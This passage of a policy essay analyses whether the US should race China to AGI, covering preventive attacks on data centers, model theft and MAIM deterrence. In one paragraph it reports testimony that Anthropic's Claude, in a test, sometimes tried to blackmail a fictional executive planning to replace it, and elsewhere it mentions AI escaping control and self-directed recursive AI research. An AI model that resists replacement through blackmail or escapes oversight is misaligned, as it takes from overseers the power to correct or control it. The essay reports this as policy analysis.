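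Other writers reach the same conclusion from the nature of the technology. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) argues that AGI would be an information technology, which has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. Rehman cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who found that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a state's ability to absorb such technologies at scale often mattered more than its ability to innovate. OpenAI gives the older example of the marine chronometer, which was invented for commercial navigation but transformed naval warfare by letting sailors determine their longitude.

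Mueller suggests that China could let the Americans reach AGI first, learn from them, and expect to put the technology to better use. This strategy would make sense if adoption is the hard part and copying AGI is much easier than inventing it.

Hawks can reply that earlier inventions could not help with their own adoption. AGI could design factories, write training manuals and manage supply chains, so adoption that once took decades might take a few years. That would shorten delays caused by a lack of expertise. It would do less to shorten delays caused by construction, testing or politics, though a government afraid of losing a war would probably find ways to shorten those too.

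Jacob Stokes of CNAS lists five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China, and argues that none would automatically produce dominance. AGI would have to perform specific valuable tasks more cost-effectively than the alternatives. He thinks turning AGI into power could sometimes prove unworkable. The table shows how these conditions and Fearon's arguments limit each mechanism.

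| Stokes's mechanism | How it could change the balance | What could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth and productive capacity | The leader can afford more of everything | Factories take time to build, and wealth alone does not coerce a nuclear power |
| Influence over the global information environment | The leader shapes what people abroad believe | People may respond by trusting nothing |
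| New military capabilities | The leader fights better | New weapons must work outside a simulation and be worth their cost |
| Large-scale misalignment or loss of control | AGI harms the country that built it, or others | The leader may have to restrict the systems it hoped to use |
| Downstream political effects | AGI strengthens or weakens a society from within | Gains in output may come with a loss of social cohesion |

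Two of the mechanisms could leave the first country to reach AGI worse off than before. A country that lost control of its system could fall behind a rival that had waited. Stokes also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, advice that only makes sense if a lead in AGI might be temporary.

Military superiority can also fail to produce the political result a country wants. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* says that even a wonder weapon would leave some of the usual constraints in place. Winter-Levy's examples are Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States lost despite having far better technology than its opponents. He also notes that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate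 an attack.

### What this means for racing and for attack

If Fearon is right, the United States has much less reason to accept serious risks to reach AGI first. It would still have some reason to compete, because a Chinese lead could endanger Taiwan and weaken American influence in Asia. But Washington could reduce those dangers in other ways, such as making its forces in the Pacific harder to hit.

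China would have less reason to attack American AI projects if it could still deter an invasion after the United States reached AGI first. But its leaders would have to believe that they could. Mueller warns that the fear of a disarming strike could be enough to motivate an attack.

Officials who seek money from Congress by claiming that AGI will bring lasting dominance also give Beijing a reason to fear American success. Lalwani wants officials to talk carefully about racing for a wonder weapon. Rehman doubts that the United States still has the money or industry to dominate a nuclear competition with both Russia and China.

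Lalwani also wants governments to check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. Securing the American arsenal would make losing the race less dangerous, whether or not AGI arrives soon. A secure Chinese arsenal would likewise make Beijing less afraid of an American AGI. Supporters of damage limitation would find a secure Chinese arsenal hard to accept, because they want the United States to be able to destroy as much of it as possible.

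## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

Skeptics such as Fearon question how much the winner of a race to AGI would gain. Other critics think the race itself could leave the United States less secure. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state races to AGI to make itself more secure.
2. Racing raises the chance that a rival will attack, that the state will lose control of its own AI, or that a rival will steal it.
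3. These added risks outweigh the security the state can expect to gain.
4. A self-interested state should therefore not race.

The argument applies even if Americans put their own interests ahead of humanity's, since they would be the first to suffer from an attack on American data centers or from an American system that escaped control. It also doesn't require trusting China, because its second step assumes that China would steal, or even attack, if it had good enough reason to.

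Most of the disagreement is over the third step, which requires comparing the dangers of racing with the dangers of holding back. How dangerous it is to hold back depends heavily on what China does.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), two researchers outside government, give the fullest version of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap*. Advocates of racing make two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that, if both are true, a race is extremely dangerous.

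If superintelligence would leave China defenseless, China's leaders have reason to stop an American project by force before it succeeds. If a superintelligent system could overpower any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman write about superintelligence rather than AGI because they think the benefits of AGI might come mainly from using it throughout the economy, in which case being first would matter less.

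Critics of racing also warn of a danger inside the United States. Whoever ran a system that could defeat every foreign military would also have power over other Americans, and could use it to carry out a coup. A race makes this harder to prevent, because speed and secrecy leave little room for public oversight. Hawks can reply that Chinese domination would end American democracy too, but defending democracy is a weaker reason to race if winning might also end it.

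In this account, the winner of the race has to get past war, loss of control and the concentration of power in turn. If the chance of getting past each were 80 percent, the chance of getting past all three would be about 51 percent.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game, so each would race only if it expected the other to. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, in which higher numbers are better. For the United States, these are:

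| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 | 0 |
| US races | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's own table, read in the usual order, swaps the 0 and the 2, which would contradict its explanation.)

If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States gets 10*p* on average by holding back and 1 + *p* by racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 percent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that even far-from-perfect checks on China's compliance could support an agreement.

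The threshold is low because, with these numbers, being the only country to hold back is barely worse than racing. Hawks would consider it much worse. If that outcome were worth −20 instead of 0, the United States would need to be about 72 percent sure that China would hold back too. The assumption of a decisive advantage partly supports the hawks, since a country that held back alone could end up at its rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a race could end just as badly, through war or loss of control.

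They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they don't. If both outcomes are equally bad, a government concerned with survival will build it. But if racing also carries a separate 15 percent chance of causing a ruinous war, its total risk rises to about 23.5 percent, and holding back is safer. Nobody can estimate these chances accurately enough to determine which choice is safer.

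### Former officials who come close

Mark Beall, who helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, made part of this argument to a House committee on June 25, 2025. He said the United States was in two races with China, according to the transcript in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The first was an ordinary contest for commercial, military and political advantage. The second was a race toward superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems. If uncontrollable AI seemed imminent, he wanted the US government to consider "a narrow dialogue with China" about reducing the risk.

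Beall wanted "deregulation and acceleration" at home rather than a halt, along with a classified program to test for loss of control. His message to Beijing was that "America will outcompete you," though there might be room to discuss limits on superintelligence if the two sides could verify them. Weeks earlier, in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) had recommended export controls, more military use of AI and diplomacy with China, and was willing to consider nationalization if necessary.

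Admiral Mike Mullen and Susan Rice went further on superintelligence but said less about China. Mullen chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and Rice was Obama's national security adviser. Both signed a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, released on October 22, 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably," as quoted by CyberScoop.

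That demand does not address what the United States should do if another country refuses to comply. It also covers only superintelligence, so a signer could still want to beat China to AGI. The signatures are good evidence that Mullen and Rice consider superintelligence too dangerous to build yet, but weak evidence that either accepts the argument that racing defeats its own purpose.

An April 2026 opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. It argues that Washington's AI strategy "risks degrading, rather than strengthening" the country's long-term position. The essay denies that any single threshold in AI confers a decisive advantage. It argues that the country that spreads AI through its economy fastest will gain most, and that China is probably ahead because its models are cheap and good enough. It also says the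 US military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model, so the country could have the best model without soldiers being able to use it.

The essay argues that racing is harmful mostly because it leads the United States to neglect AI adoption and workers who lose their jobs. It makes no argument about losing control of AI, but it does identify security risks in cyber weapons, autonomous weapons and unintended escalation, for which it proposes narrow controls and safety agreements that governments can enforce.

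Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, in which case racing toward it could provoke a war. The Cipher Brief essay denies that it would, in which case coming first would justify much less risk. The hawks' best reply to both arguments is that AGI would give an advantage that is large but not decisive. It might help China take Taiwan, for example, without frightening either China or the United States into attacking the other's data centers. Neither the paper nor the essay rules this out.

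### How rivalry weakens safety

Miles Brundage argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that racing carefully to avoid accidents is difficult, because competition rewards companies and governments for cutting corners on safety and security. He thinks this is already happening among AI companies, and he expects the consequences to grow from faulty consumer products to catastrophic security failures as the technology improves.

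Suppose a company could reduce the chance of a serious accident by delaying a model for two months of tests. The company would bear most of the cost of the delay, since customers might go elsewhere, but everyone would share the benefit. It might therefore skip the tests even if its managers would gladly run them if competitors did too. A government could solve this by requiring tests from every company, but a government in a race has its own reason to avoid delay. Brundage wants to restrain competition without ending it, through baseline safety standards, ways to verify them and incentives to follow them.

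At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Johnson suggested that safety and speed conflict. Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark disagreed, comparing safety work to the airbags and seat belts that make people more willing to buy cars. He said Anthropic had so far seen no tradeoff. But when Representative Ro Khanna later asked about mandatory outside checks on high-risk AI, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of "weighing safety versus moving ahead as quickly as possible."

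Clark's comparison works best for failures that customers can see. A buyer can tell whether a chatbot gives reliable answers but is unlikely to know whether it would resist being shut down. Clark described an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude model sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional executive who planned to replace it. He stressed that the situation was extreme and that nobody had seen this behavior in the real world.

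Thomas Mahnken, head of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, gave the hawkish answer. He agreed that too much emphasis on safety could slow the United States down, and he worried more that Americans would "tie ourselves in knots" over possible harms. He suspected that China was having no similar conversation, although Chinese regulators and party publications have since warned about loss of control. But he also told the committee that letting the free market rule would be a mistake, so his position leaves some room for Brundage's standards.

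Beall and Clark added that the United States could lose the race if an accident provoked a political backlash. Beall compared AI to nuclear energy. He thinks a hands-off approach to nuclear power may have led to an accident, and then to regulation so heavy that the country lost access to much of the technology. The comparison is debatable, since the federal government licensed American reactors from the start. Even so, a hawk who cares only about beating China has reason to fear a disaster that turns the public against AI.

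### Paying for a rival's AI

A leader that cannot protect its work ends up paying for its rival's progress. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, gets a finished system. A thief who learns only the training methods still has to build the system but can avoid many failed experiments. A rival can also make a partial copy without a break-in by training its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, a technique called distillation.

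Suppose China could always copy the best American model one month after it was finished. The American lead would then be one month, no matter how fast American companies moved. If a crash program finished AGI six months early, China would also get it six months early.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) argues that the United States is already close to this situation. The report, written for Gladstone AI, a company that studies the security of advanced AI, draws on a year of research and interviews with more than 100 specialists. It concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, and that until the labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose." Harris and Harris fear that when an American lab comes close to superintelligence, China could copy what it needs, quietly sabotage the lab and have Chinese companies finish the work.

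A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company knew about the danger of theft but expected to fall behind if it improved security, though he said he was guessing at its motives. If he was right, racing is one cause of the poor security, as the self-defeat argument requires. If the labs are simply careless, the risk of theft is a reason to improve security but not much of a reason to avoid racing.

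Much of the report's evidence is hard to check because it comes from unnamed insiders and the public version has redactions. The report also cites known cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI secrets to Chinese firms and Chinese state-backed hackers who obtained a key to sensitive data on Microsoft's servers. These cases show that China has the means and motive to steal from American companies, but not that it has penetrated every lab. Beall cofounded Gladstone, so his testimony is not independent support for the report.

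There is more public evidence of distillation. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, testified to the House committee on April 16 and cited documents that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each issued that February. All three companies have a commercial interest in blaming Chinese rivals for copying, but the House Homeland Security Committee also attributes much of China's apparent progress to it. A secret government program would be less exposed to distillation than a company that sells access to its models, though spies could still steal the program's model weights.

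Harris and Harris do not conclude that the United States should stay out of the race. They want any national project to have a new, secure data center and to work with intelligence operations that disrupt similar projects abroad. They think the expense and disruption of such a project would be far better than a world in which China builds superintelligence first. But they say that essential infrastructure takes years to build, while many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to automate most software engineering within a year. If both estimates are right, the United States may have to choose between getting AGI as early as possible and keeping it safe from theft.

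Better security also has a strategic drawback. Katzke and Futerman argue that China will keep up if it can spy on an American project, and may attack the project if it cannot. Moving the work to a few guarded sites would make it easier to destroy. But the risks of theft and attack partly offset each other, because a rival that can copy the system has less reason to bomb it. A fair estimate of the risks of racing should not count both in full.

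Hawks can also point out that a stolen model needs chips to run. If the United States kept its large lead in computing power, it could run far more copies of the same system to do more research, so theft would shrink the American advantage without eliminating it. This argument works only if export controls are effective. Beall told the committee that smugglers had moved an estimated 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024.

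### If China keeps going

The hawks' most important reply is that stopping would not make the United States safe if China continued. Representative Jill Tokuda, who was not defending a race, asked the witnesses whether China or Russia might lose control of an advanced system and cause worldwide harm "regardless of whether we get our own houses into order." Clark had already said of AI accidents that "we can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

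This reply is most convincing about loss of control, because a Chinese system that escaped could spread to American networks. It is less convincing about theft and attacks on American data centers, because an American halt would give Chinese labs less to copy and remove China's main reason to attack. But these benefits would matter little if China reached superintelligence first and used it to dominate the United States.

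Katzke and Futerman accept that racing is rational for a state that expects its rival to race. They therefore propose that both countries agree to hold back and verify each other's compliance. Their argument gives Washington a strong reason to seek such an agreement, but it does not show that the United States should stop racing without one.

Katzke and Futerman think the checks are feasible, relying partly on earlier work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that arms control is easiest when inspectors can tell military from civilian uses and the technology is not integrated into the economy. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need enormous data centers and nobody would yet depend on the finished system. Vaynman and Volpe are less hopeful about AI in general. Their chapter for Kreps and colleagues places AI in a "dead zone" for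 arms control because its military and civilian uses are so closely connected.

Both pairs could be right if a superintelligence project looked different from commercial AI development. That may be hard to arrange because private companies are building the largest data centers and say they want to build superintelligence in them. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

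The argument's first step may be wrong too, because governments sometimes want more than security. At the June 2025 hearing, Representative Ritchie Torres called for pursuing AI dominance with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. He expected that whichever country reached superintelligence first would become the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. If either government valued winning alone more than shared restraint, it would have reason to cheat even when it was sure the other was complying. Verification could expose the cheating, but preventing it would require a credible penalty.

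## Why a bid for AGI dominance could provoke an attack

Attacking a nuclear power is so dangerous that a rival's leaders would use force against an American AGI project only if they believed waiting was even more dangerous. Political scientists call an attack made for this reason preventive. The puzzle is why the two governments would not strike a deal, since a deal would spare both the damage of fighting.

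### The promise a rising state cannot make

James Fearon gave the standard answer in a 1995 article, "Rationalist Explanations for War," thirty years before he wrote about AGI. War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some way to divide what they are disputing that both would prefer to fighting. A state that expects to become much stronger could offer its rival such a deal, but once it was stronger it could demand more, and nobody could hold it to its word. The rival may therefore fight while it still can, even if the rising state has no plans to attack and intends to keep its promise.

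The two states could try to avoid the problem by agreeing that neither will build AGI. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models such an agreement as a repeated game in which each state can comply, race openly or cheat in secret until AGI arrives. Cheating is risky early on because the other state has years to punish it. As AGI seems to get closer, less time remains for punishment, and verification deters less. Near the end, according to the paper, only measures that tie a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand might still work. One such measure could be a promised share of the benefits, but it would depend on the winner keeping its word, which is the difficulty Fearon identified.

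### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two states are dividing 100 points' worth of territory, influence and security. The rival holds 45 points today and would hold 10 if the leader's AGI project succeeded. If the rival stopped the project by bombing it, it would lose 20 of its 45 points through retaliation and reduced trade. That would leave it with 25 points, more than the 10 it would have if the project succeeded.

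Let *p* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the project will succeed. If the rival waits, it can expect to hold 45(1 − *p*) + 10*p* points, or 45 − 35*p*. Bombing is better when 25 is more than 45 − 35*p*, so when *p* is above 20/35, or about 57 percent. If covert sabotage would stop the project just as surely and the rival would lose only 5 points, the threshold falls to 5/35, or about 14 percent.

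A deal would leave both states better off than bombing. If the project were certain to succeed, the leader could promise to leave the rival 30 points, more than the 25 it would have after an attack, and the leader would have 70 instead of today's 55. But the rival attacks because it can foresee that the leader, once it had AGI, could take another 20 points from it.

In the example so far, the attack always works. Now let *s* be the chance that it works, and assume that a failed attack leaves the project's prospects unchanged. The attack then saves the rival 35*ps* points on average, and it is worthwhile only if this exceeds the points the rival loses by carrying it out. The table shows how high *p* must be before the rival attacks.

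| Chance that the attack works | Bombing, cost 20 | Covert sabotage, cost 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 14% |
| 80% | 71% | 18% |
| 50% | Never worthwhile | 29% |

Bombing that works half the time can save the attacker at most 17.5 points, which is less than the 20 points the attacker would lose by bombing. Sabotage with the same odds is still attractive to a rival that thinks the project has a one-in-three chance of success. The unreliability of attacks is therefore a reason to worry less about bombing, but it reduces the concern about hacking and other sabotage much less.

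### What the rival believes

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, examines the decision to attack in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He does not expect AGI before the 2030s. He argues that deterrence depends less on the actual pace of progress and powers of AGI than on what leaders believe about them.

In the example, the rival's leaders expect to keep 10 points if the project succeeds. A different expectation could change their decision, even with the same technology. If they expected to keep 30, they would have only 15 to lose and would never give up 20 to bomb the project. If they expected to keep nothing, they would bomb it once they put its chance of success above 44 percent.

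Mueller points out that an attack requires both a motive and a failure of deterrence. China's leaders may lack the motive. If they plan to copy American advances and make better use of them, an attack would destroy work they hope to steal. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI owned by a private company.

Mueller uses "preventive attack" broadly. The target could be a data center, a chip factory, a power line, the model itself, or the people who build and finance it. The methods include missiles, hacking, assassination and threats. A state that already had AGI might also attack to keep others from getting it. Mueller notes that a preemptive war against an imminent threat may be legal, but a preventive war usually is not.

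### Averting an attack

**Denial** means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A government could defend its data centers against missiles, hide or harden them, and spread the work over enough sites that losing one would not matter. In the example, these measures lower *s*. Their main drawback is that the defender takes on the burden in advance, including slower AI progress, while the attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. Mueller adds that low odds do not deter an attacker who has almost nothing to lose by trying. With the numbers above, if a hacking attempt would lose the attacker half a point and had a 5 percent chance of working, it would be worth making once *p* passed 29 percent.

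Denial can also include striking the rival's weapons before the rival can use them. Mueller warns that such a strike could start the war it was meant to avoid.

**Punishment** means threatening to retaliate so severely that an attack isn't worth it. The United States already has forces that could do China enormous harm, so this looks cheaper than guarding every laboratory and power station. Threatening only the rival's AI projects may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might accept damage to its own projects in exchange for damage to the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for the opponent's queen. The United States therefore has to threaten something the rival values more, and the rival has to believe the threat.

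The United States could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for missile strikes that wrecked much of its AI industry, but not for the failure of a few servers. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that Washington treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the United States, but does not specify which companies. Mueller sees a problem with explicit red lines, which is that a rival can work out exactly what it could attack safely. Leaving the companies unspecified would avoid this problem, but it would also let the rival guess that a small attack did not count.

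To punish sabotage, the leader also has to know who did it. If the leader in the example had a one-in-three chance of tracing the sabotage and making the rival lose as much as it would by bombing, the rival's average loss from sabotage would rise from 5 points to 10. Sabotage would then make sense for the rival only if it put *p* above 29 percent, instead of 14. Better tools for tracing attacks would discourage sabotage without threatening anyone who hadn't committed it, and Mueller considers them clearly worth having.

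**Reassurance** means making the rival less afraid of the consequences of not attacking. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941, which entered a disastrous war because its leaders thought the alternative was worse. The United States could share technology with Chinese companies, open some of its work to inspection, or deliberately leave its data centers vulnerable so that Beijing could still stop a project that went too far. All of these measures depend on trust that Washington and Beijing lack. Governments can also withdraw their promises, and reputations change slowly. Deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange because the American AI industry is large, privately owned and has many duplicate parts.

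The three approaches conflict with one another. A country cannot protect its data centers as well as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival. Sharing technology may calm the rival but also help it attack. Mueller favors measures that cause few such conflicts, such as spare capacity, and he wants dialogue with Beijing and less exaggeration of what AGI will do. But he concedes that Washington has little influence over expectations compared with companies that attract investors by raising them.

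*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) turned this into a broader strategy. It recommends that the United States prioritize avoiding disaster, whatever the pace of AI progress, and strengthen its AI industry against attack while preparing for rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, David Frelinger said that expectations about the future make countries behave unpredictably and that some fears of AGI are "self-induced." The strategy would make an attack on the United States less likely to succeed. It would do less to deter a Chinese leader who was convinced that American AGI meant the end of his government, because he might think even a poor chance of stopping it was worth taking.

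### Stokes on a Chinese lead

The theory applies to whichever state is behind. IAPS makes the same point about the game-theoretic case for sabotage, and adds that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Most writers imagine China as the attacker because the United States leads, but Jacob Stokes considered the United States as the attacker in his August 2026 report for CNAS.

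Stokes divides the emergence of AGI into four phases. In the first, the United States and China are both pursuing AGI. In the second, one is on the verge of it. In the third, only one has it, and in the fourth, both do. He expects the two states to face different choices and risks as each gets closer to AGI, but warns that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or if outsiders cannot see it arrive.

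The logic of preventive war suggests that the second phase, when one state is on the cusp of AGI, would be the most dangerous. The state that is behind has little time left but may still be able to stop the project. In the first phase, while both are still working toward AGI, it can hope to catch up, so spying and minor sabotage probably look better than war. Once the leader has AGI, an attack may come too late, unless the leader needs months or years to turn AGI into military power. The leader might then be tempted to attack first to protect its monopoly. When both have AGI, neither has a reason to attack to keep the other from getting it, although they could still fight over other things. The blurring that Stokes describes would add to the danger, because a government could mistake the first phase for the second and attack a project that was years from success.

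Stokes discusses increasingly dangerous options for a United States that had fallen behind. TechRadar quotes him as writing that the lagging state could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation." The last option is an attack with missiles and bombs, which he calls the most dangerous and the most likely to escalate. According to Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures*, he also notes that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions."

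This ordering matches the worked example, in which a rival turns to sabotage long before it would consider bombing. But the example assumes that the attacker can estimate *p*. To do that, a government would have to know how close the other side was to AGI, and a false alarm could start a war. Stokes recommends a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems, which would help with the estimate. Azernews reports that he also wants Washington to work out what intelligence would justify increasingly aggressive measures.

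### An exercise, and the headlines about it

In the CNAS report, Stokes recommends a scenario exercise to learn when and how Washington could try to block a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and neither recommendation calls for bombing.

Much of the coverage did not distinguish between proposing to study an option and proposing to carry it out. TechRadar ran a headline that begins "Bomb Chinese data centers." *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was more careful in its summary, which refers to preparing drills. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, calls the strikes a recommendation.

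The critics have a point, because an exercise about when to intervene treats intervention as something the United States might do. The officials taking part might conclude that they could never be sure enough of China's progress to justify an attack, or that bombing would gain them only a few months, but they might also come away with a plan. People who think a strike on a nuclear power should be unthinkable consider even planning one a step in the wrong direction.

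If Mueller is right about beliefs, Beijing's reading matters more than the critics'. *Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism." It stresses that CNAS's founders include Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House, and warns that such ideas could become official policy. The editorial is propaganda as well as analysis, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately fear, but it shows how easily an American study of contingencies can be mistaken for a statement of intent. An American reader would probably react the same way to a Chinese exercise on bombing data centers in Virginia.

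TechRadar asks whether China would be justified in attacking to stop an American AGI project. Fearon's theory doesn't settle this, because it explains why a state might attack, not whether it should. But an American official who is persuaded by the case for stopping a Chinese project has to expect that someone in Beijing is persuaded by the same case for stopping American projects, which are further along.

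### Attacks on nuclear programs

States have used force several times to keep others from getting nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges in Iran. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. In each case the attackers feared what the other state could do later, so the cases support the theory that a shift in power can provoke an attack.

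Attacks on nuclear programs have not always ended them. Syria did not rebuild its bombed reactor, but Iraq went on to pursue a secret enrichment program, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War, and Iran kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet. An AGI project could be harder to stop permanently, because researchers would keep their knowledge and the code can exist in many copies. It could also be easier to delay, since the largest data centers are hard to hide and advanced chips take time to replace. China might find these chips harder to replace than the United States would, because it has fewer of them.

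None of those targets had nuclear weapons, so the cases are a limited guide to the United States and China. Two other cases are closer to their situation. American officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson considered attacking China's nuclear program, but the United States let China test its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969, after fighting China along their border, the Soviet Union sounded out foreign governments about a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. China had a small arsenal by then, and the Soviet Union did not strike, though it was far stronger and had good reason to expect China to grow more dangerous.

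### Strikes on data centers in 2026

Iran recently showed that a state would treat commercial computing as a target in war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Truthdig's *Bombs Over Big Tech*. The Intercept (2026) calls the strikes the first deliberate attack on private data centers in military history and quotes an account of structural damage, fires and lost power. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) also reports them and explains that operators had protected such buildings against intruders but not drones and missiles.

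Data centers came under fire in Iran and elsewhere. Georgia Tech cites a report that a missile, apparently American or Israeli, struck a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah on March 11. Iranian state media claimed another attack on April 2, against an Oracle facility in Dubai.

These strikes are good evidence that data centers are fragile and that governments at war will hit them, but not that a government would start a war to stop AGI. The United States and Israel were already bombing Iran, and the Amazon facilities that were hit provided cloud services to customers in the region. Mueller expects AI facilities to be possible targets in any large war, including one over Taiwan that had nothing to do with fear of AGI.

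The strikes interrupted apps and banking, and Truthdig quotes Amazon urging customers to move their work to other regions. A bank can run its software in another country, but a company training its most advanced model on one enormous cluster may have nowhere comparable to move it. The project most likely to frighten a rival could therefore also be among the hardest to protect by spreading it out.

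### Why nuclear powers have held back

The worked example leaves out the risk of nuclear war, the danger that has done the most to restrain nuclear powers. If bombing carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear war, and the rival counted such a war as a loss of 1,000 points, its average loss from attacking would rise by 20 points, to 40. The rival could lose at most 35 points by waiting, so it would not bomb the project even if it were certain the project would succeed.

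Nuclear weapons also make it safer for China to wait rather than attack. Fearon argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AGI would leave nuclear deterrence intact. If he is right, China would lose less by letting the United States win the race, which weakens the case for applying his own theory of preventive war to AGI.

That restraint depends on what China's leaders believe. If they feared that AGI would let the United States disarm them, they would have a reason to act early. They might start with sabotage rather than bombing, since in the example sabotage becomes attractive at a much lower level of fear.

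Mueller thinks major wars between great powers will remain the easiest kind of aggression to deter because the losses they would bring are so obvious. He worries more about small or hidden attacks, which leaders may think they can get away with. The public record is a poor guide to how common hidden attacks are, because the most successful ones may never be discovered. If the victim does discover one, it could retaliate, and neither government can be sure beforehand how far the retaliation would go.

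## Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, March 2025) proposed that if rivals would attack a project they feared, governments could use the prospect of attack as a reason for everyone to hold back. The paper called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

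In 2023 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had already called for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers would threaten sabotage even without such an agreement, because each would be protecting itself.

### A strategy in three parts

MAIM, the deterrence part of the strategy, concerns other great powers. The nonproliferation part would keep advanced chips and dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, who might use them for biological weapons or cyberattacks. The competitiveness part would strengthen the American economy and military through AI, partly by making more chips at home. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney support nonproliferation and competitiveness but doubt that the deterrence would work.

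Competitiveness can conflict with deterrence, since rivals would want to sabotage a country that competes too well. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of the strategy said that the gap between countries matters, not how advanced any one of them becomes. By that reasoning, the United States could safely keep improving its AI as long as China kept up, but this is hard to reconcile with US restrictions on China's supply of chips.

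### The objection to a Manhattan Project

The USCC had recommended its crash program for AGI about four months earlier. Hendrycks and colleagues object that such a program assumes China would acquiesce. They argue that, by the logic of preventive war, China would instead have reason to stop it.

The US government could not hide the project, because the data centers would be visible from space and spies would probably get inside. It would also struggle to keep the project safe. The most likely route to dominance is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. A government in a hurry would have strong reasons to start one, but people would then have little control over how the systems designed their successors.

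The risk of sabotage is a good argument against announcing a bid for dominance, but less clearly one against a government program in particular. If China fears the technology itself, a private company close to superintelligence should alarm it just as much. A federal program would mainly remove any doubt about who would control the result.

### How MAIM would work

The process begins when a government learns, through spying or satellite images, that a rival's project could lead to superintelligence. If the rival kept control of a superintelligence, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, the AI could threaten everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think national survival is at stake in both cases, so the government would want to stop the project even if it couldn't tell which outcome was more likely.

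The attacker would start with mild measures and go further only if they failed. This escalation ladder runs from espionage to covert sabotage, then to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centers, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. MIRI notes that escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down and shows the attacker whether harsher measures are necessary.

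Each government would expect this response to its own projects, so neither would make a bid for dominance. If MAIM worked perfectly, neither would have to carry out the open attacks at the top of the ladder.

### A prediction and a recommendation

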